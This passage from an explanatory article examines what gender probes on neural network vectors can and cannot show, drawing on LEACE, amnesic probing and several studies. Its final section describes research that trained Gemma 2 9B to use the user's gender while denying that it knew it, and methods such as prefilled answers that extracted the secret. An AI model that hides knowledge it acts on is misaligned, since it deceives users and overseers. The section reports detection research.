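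Whitney and colleagues object that description length also depends on the size of the dataset, so the ranking of two representations can change as data are added. They describe a task in which each input is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the original string.

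Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. A probe can use the noisy label immediately, but it still needs about 0.47 bits to encode each true label, however many examples it has seen. A probe that uses the original string to solve for the secret positions needs at most 100 bits in total, and then predicts every label correctly.

| Labels to transmit | Bits with the noisy label | Bits with the original string |
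|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | up to 100 |
| 1,000 | 469 | up to 100 |

A study would rank the noisy label above the original string with 100 labels, but below it with 1,000. Whitney and colleagues add that description length has no built-in standard for success and can rank representations even when there isn't enough data to solve the task with any of them. They propose setting a target for the probe's loss in advance, then measuring how many examples the probe needs to reach it. If a gender probe hasn't reached the target after 1,600 people, it may need 2,000, or no number may be enough.

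### What a linear failure proves

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if the average vector is the same in every class. A constant predictor ignores the vector and gives every input the same score. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy is convex in the score **w**·**h** + b.

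If women and men have the same average vector, a constant predictor does at least as well as any linear probe. Because the loss is convex, replacing each woman's score with the women's average score can't increase the average loss among women, and the same holds for men. A linear probe's average score in a group is its score for the group's average vector, so after the replacement everyone has the same score.

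The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If the average vectors for men and women differ, some linear probe has a lower loss than the best constant predictor. The constant predictor's weights are all zero. Moving them slightly in the direction from the men's average to the women's raises women's average score relative to men's. For small enough weights, the change in loss depends almost entirely on these two average scores, so the loss falls.

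The failure of a linear probe can thus prove that women and men have the same average vector and that no coordinate correlates with gender. This follows if the best logistic regression in the whole population has exactly the same cross-entropy as a constant predictor. If it does slightly better, we can estimate how far apart the averages are by assuming that the vectors are normally distributed with the same spread for women and men. For example, a cross-entropy of 0.98 bits then means that the averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart.

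In a finite sample, a probe can fail even though the population averages differ. Vectors can also contain information about gender when the averages are equal, as in the example with two signs, where both genders have the average vector (0, 0).

*LEACE* uses the theorem for concept erasure, which changes vectors so that a given kind of probe can no longer read an attribute. It makes the class averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that for an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction after rescaling the data to have equal variance in all directions. When *LEACE* applied the method to BERT vectors of biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

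Failed attempts with practical probes can't prove that the information is absent. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and all of those probes could miss it. The paper doesn't claim that the gender information is gone. It conjectures that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear probe while preserving the vectors' other uses is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

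### A linear rule that logistic regression misses

Even the statement that no linear predictor beats a constant one applies only to convex losses, which don't include accuracy. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate and there are two equally common classes. In class A, the value is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. In class B, it is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Both classes have an average of 0, so logistic regression gives every case a probability of 0.5, with a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

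But the rule "A if the value is negative, otherwise B" is right two times in three. Logistic regression could follow this rule with a negative weight. The table shows the loss for a weight of −0.5 and an offset of zero.

| Class | Value | Share of the class | Rule is right? | Probability given to the correct class | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2/3 | yes | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| A | 2 | 1/3 | no | 0.27 | 1.89 |
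| B | 1 | 2/3 | yes | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| B | −2 | 1/3 | no | 0.27 | 1.89 |

The average loss is 1.09 bits, more than the 1 bit for guessing. The cases that the rule gets wrong are half as common as the ones it gets right, but they lie twice as far from zero, so the probe is more confident about them. A smaller weight reduces both the loss from these mistakes and the gain from the correct answers, and the best weight is zero.

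AUC, which measures only how often a probe ranks pairs correctly, gives a third result. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the two classes have equal averages. Here, the score behind the 67% accurate rule ranks a member of A above a member of B in only 4/9 of pairs, an AUC of 0.44. Reversing the score gives 0.56. A researcher could therefore find chance-level cross-entropy, accuracy well above chance and AUC slightly below chance for the same coordinate.

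The coordinate contains the full bit, because each of the four values occurs in only one class. A probe with a hidden layer could classify every case correctly. Averages that match exactly are unlikely in ordinary vectors, but erasure methods such as *LEACE* are designed to produce them. After erasure, a logistic regression that performs at chance confirms that the averages match, but finding out whether any gender information remains requires a different kind of probe.

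## Does a failed or weak probe show that the model does not use gender?

A probe reads a network's vectors without changing them, so its score can't show whether the network's output depends on what the probe reads. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing something about gender and checking whether the output changes too. The researcher can edit the text, for example by replacing "she" with "he", or edit the vectors while the network processes the text, for example by removing the direction that a gender probe has found.

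### Four combinations of probe and intervention

| Probe | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Gender is readable, and the model probably uses it | Gender is readable, but nothing suggests that this output depends on it |
| Fails | The model uses gender in a form or place that the probe missed, or the intervention changed something besides gender | Gender may be absent, or both tests may have missed it |

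When a probe and an intervention disagree, the intervention is better evidence of whether the model uses gender. If changing only "she" to "he" in the text changes the output, some of the vectors in between must carry information about gender. A probe that failed on this network was therefore applied to the wrong vectors or was the wrong kind of probe.

An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because gender might still affect outputs that the researcher didn't measure. For example, a model might suggest the same career for Nora and Noah but describe them with different adjectives.

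If a vector contained no information about gender, the model couldn't use gender through that vector. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, but a complete failure of linear probes at the last layer does limit how the model can use gender. Language models typically compute the score of each possible next word as a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates. By the theorem behind *LEACE*, if linear probes fail completely, women and men have the same average vector, so each word has the same average score for both. Individual predictions can still differ with gender, because scores with the same average can be distributed differently.

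### Readable information that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data that made a property useless for the task, then probed for that property. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the data, the main verbs of both sentences were always in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs. The table gives the accuracy of probes with one hidden layer on a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, against a baseline of 50%.

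| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When training on the full data started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

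The program that sorted the sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense data probably contained some other tenses. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings of the letters a and b. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into half of the strings at random. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

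So a network can encode a property that its task doesn't require. The experiments don't quite establish that the output doesn't depend on the property, since an irrelevant letter could still affect some of the answers, and only intervening on that letter would show whether it does.

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one". If networks encode a lot of information incidentally, a successful gender probe is little evidence that the network uses gender, while a failed one at least narrows down what the network could be using. That is reasonable if the probe can extract all the information that the rest of the network can. Otherwise, the failure may only reflect the probe's limits.

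### Removing what the probe has found

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which turns a probe into an intervention. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied it to gender. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts gender from the vectors at one layer.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's direction, so that this classifier no longer works.
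3. Fit a new classifier to the changed vectors and remove its direction as well. Repeat this until no linear classifier beats the baseline.
4. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the network and compare the output with the original output.

The repetition matters because, as Gonen and Goldberg found, removing a single gender direction leaves gender easy to read along others.

Jacovi and colleagues used a RoBERTa model that predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, choosing among 27 occupations with 87.5% accuracy. For pairs of occupations, they divided the probability of the predicted occupation by the combined probability of both, and measured how far this share fell when they removed gender from the model's final vectors.

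| Predicted occupation | Alternative | Men in each occupation | Fall in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 9% and 62% | 0.804 |
| Professor | Teacher | 55% and 41% | 0.225 |
| Accountant | Psychologist | 63% and 37% | 0.108 |
| Nurse | Physician | 9% and 47% | 0.084 |

The output clearly depends on the directions that the procedure removed, but the effect may not all come from gender. When Jacovi and colleagues instead masked the names and pronouns in the biographies, the share for paralegals against attorneys fell by only about 0.105. Other clues to gender that remained in the text may explain part of the difference. But a share can't exceed 1, so the fall of 0.804 means that after the procedure the model strongly preferred "attorney" for people it had called paralegals. In these data, anything that distinguishes paralegals from attorneys also helps to predict gender,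 so the procedure probably removed information about the occupations themselves.

Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much damage comes from removing directions in general. It wouldn't solve this problem, because random directions are unlikely to contain much information about the occupations.

Amnesic probing is of no use after a failed probe, because a first classifier that is no better than guessing gives no meaningful direction to remove. In the earlier example where gender is the product of two signs, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero, so step 2 leaves every vector as it was and the output can't change. The intervention's lack of effect follows automatically from the probe's failure, but a researcher might report the two as independent findings.

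Even successful removal eliminates only the gender information that linear classifiers can find, so later layers may still use gender information in another form. Jacovi and colleagues note that if removing an attribute at the final layer leaves the output unchanged, this shows only that the final layer did not use the attribute, since earlier layers may already have used it.

The researchers found a case of this kind in a RoBERTa model that judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Earlier research had found that such models treat words like "no" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction, but amnesic probing for negation was inconclusive. Two of the researchers therefore rewrote second sentences by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning. This moved the model's preference towards "contradiction" by 0.195 relative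 to "follows" and by 0.051 relative to "neither". The researchers suspect that the model used negation but that its last layer no longer encoded it in a detectable form.

Editing the text doesn't depend on a probe, so it is the better intervention when a gender probe has failed. But swapping a name can also change the person's apparent age, class or nationality.

### When the speaker's voice is the only clue

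The speech translation study by Fucci and colleagues lets us compare weak probe scores with a system's output. They used sentences in which English speakers refer to themselves and the translation has to be masculine or feminine, as with *né* and *née*. The English words don't indicate which form is correct, so the system can only go by the voice. The table shows averages over Spanish, French and Italian. They applied the probe to the vectors that the translating part of each system receives, which in ZeroSwot and Seamless are the vectors after the adapter.

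| System | Probe's F-score | Feminine forms for women | Feminine forms for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder model | 94.6 | 78.5% | 7.8% |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 25.1% |
| Seamless | 54.0 | 14.3% | 9.8% |

A system that didn't use the speaker's gender would use feminine forms equally often for women and men. Seamless comes close to this. ZeroSwot uses feminine forms twice as often for women as for men, so it does use the speaker's gender, even though its probe score is only 61.4.

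However, the score was a fairly good measure of how much gender information ZeroSwot could use. Averaged over the two genders, the probe classified about 63% of speakers correctly, and ZeroSwot chose the right form for 63% of the words. Before the adapter, the probe's F-score was 89.6, so probing only there would have greatly overestimated how much gender information reaches the translation.

Fucci and colleagues report a correlation between probe scores and the accuracy of the translated forms, with an R² of 0.99. The correlation is based on only three systems and three languages, and most of it comes from differences between the systems. Within Seamless the order is reversed, and the language with the lowest probe score has the highest accuracy. The systems also differ in design and training, so the correlation can't establish that the readable gender information causes the correct translations.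 The women and men recorded said different things, which may explain some of the gap in feminine forms. Recording a woman and a man reading the same sentences would remove that difference.

When the voice provides little usable information, the systems still have to produce a gendered form, and they mostly produce the masculine. The probe on Seamless erred in the opposite direction. It correctly classified 86% to 90% of the women but only 24% to 32% of the men, so it labelled most speakers as women, while the system translated most of them as men. The errors of a weak probe therefore don't indicate which gender the system's translations will favour.

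Seamless uses the speaker's gender least, and it gives women the wrong form about 86% of the time. So even if a failed gender probe correctly indicates that a system doesn't use gender, it isn't evidence that the system serves women and men equally well.

### Names at the end of a letter

*It's How You Ask* reports a weak probe score for an attribute that also had no apparent effect on the output. Its prompts asked for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and each ended with an instruction to sign off with a particular woman's or man's name. The probe's accuracy was at best 0.717 for the name's gender, compared with 0.988 for whether the prompt was in a style associated with women or men. Style affected how complex the resulting letters were, but the name had no significant effect. The paper concludes that the network encodes the name's gender but that this doesn't influence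 what it writes.

The low probe score adds little support to this conclusion. To follow the instruction, the model has to keep the name available somewhere until it signs the letter. A probe applied at the name itself would also easily learn a short list of common names. The obvious explanation for the low score is that averaging over the whole text diluted the signal.

However, the probe for style was also at chance at layer 0, before the network has processed anything. The email prompts in the style associated with women contained about nine hedges such as "maybe" on average, compared with about three in the other version, and an average of the word vectors should make this difference easy to detect. Chance accuracy would make sense if the software had read only the last token, which may be identical in every prompt. In that case, the 0.717 would reflect how much information about the name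 had reached that token. Either way, the score doesn't measure how clearly the model encodes gender at the name, which would require a probe on the name's own tokens.

The evidence that names don't affect the output is also mixed. In job applications, the style of the prompt changed the average word length of the response by 0.14 letters, while the gender of the name changed it by only 0.03, which supports the paper's conclusion. In emails, the differences were 0.055 letters for style and 0.045 for the name. Only the style difference was significant, but the two estimates are too similar to show that style matters and names don't.

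The probe results and the response results may come from different models. The probes used Llama, while the paper says that its results on responses come from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, and it names no other model for the experiment with names. The paper also intervened on Llama by replacing the vectors for one version of a prompt with those for the other. The output changed most when the vectors were replaced at layer 0, which is close to replacing the prompt itself. The paper reports no such test for names, so it leaves open whether Llama uses them.

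### Does "she" change the representation of "plumber"?

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested whether a model's vector for a person's occupation encodes that person's gender when the sentence states it clearly. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, then trained a linear probe to predict gender from its last-layer vectors for words such as "father" and "queen". The probe was over 92% accurate on words it had not been trained on. They then applied it to the occupation word in sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and checked whether its prediction matched the subject's gender.

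It did so 82.5% of the time when the sentence agreed with the stereotype and 43.7% of the time when the sentence contradicted it. Converting the scores into the share of occupation vectors on the female side makes the pattern clearer. The table covers job titles without a feminine ending, which Dutch speakers use for both women and men.

| Occupation | Female subject | Male subject |
|---|---|---|
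| Mostly men | 9% | 7% |
| Mostly women | 60% | 60% |

The subject had almost no effect on which side the occupation fell. Feminine endings had a much larger effect. With a female subject and a title like *directrice* ("female director"), the vector was on the female side 83% of the time even for occupations held mostly by men. But in that case the occupation word itself marks the gender.

This read-out failed as a probe of the subject's gender, although the same direction worked well on inherently gendered words. One reason could be that the score counts only which side of the boundary a vector is on, so it wouldn't change if "she" moved the vector for "plumber" a fair distance towards the female side without crossing the boundary. The network could also encode a woman's being a plumber along another direction, since that is a different kind of fact from the meaning of "queen". Klein and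 colleagues could check both explanations by comparing the positions of the same occupation after "she" and "he", and by training a new probe on the occupation vectors with the subject's gender as the label.

Their title says that BERT "ignores" explicit cues, which is a claim about use, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure the model's output. BERT doesn't need gender in the vector for "plumber" to predict a later pronoun, because attention can get it directly from "she". A simple test would be to continue the sentence with a masked possessive, as in "She is a plumber and loves ___ work", and compare the probabilities of the Dutch words for "her" and "his". If the model reliably gave "her" the higher probability, it would be using the cue even though the occupation vector showed no sign of it.

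### A model that denies knowing the user's gender

Tests of the output can fail as well. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chat model Gemma 2 9B to act on the user's gender while denying that they knew it. The training data included 500 questions on subjects such as health, with answers that always suited a woman in one version and a man in the other. None of the text stated the gender outright, and further examples taught the model to refuse when asked about it.

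When asked directly for the user's gender, the female version replied that it had no information. But on multiple-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the trained models did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. Someone who relied on the direct question would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use gender.

Cywiński and colleagues then gave a smaller model various kinds of evidence and had it guess the gender. Some of the evidence came from untrained read-outs of the internal vectors, including the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vectors into predictions of the next word. These read-outs improved the guesses, but the same read-outs from the original model didn't. The researchers got better results from a different test of the output, in which they wrote the beginning of an answer that gave the secret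 away and let the model complete it. The smaller model then guessed correctly more than 90% of the time.

The internal read-outs did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret. Its vectors during the refusal may then contain no trace of the gender, even though its weights still store it, and any probe of those vectors could fail for the same reason. A trained probe would also have trouble because this model assumes that every user has the same gender. Comparing the model's vectors for women and men can't reveal that assumption, however strongly it affects the answers.
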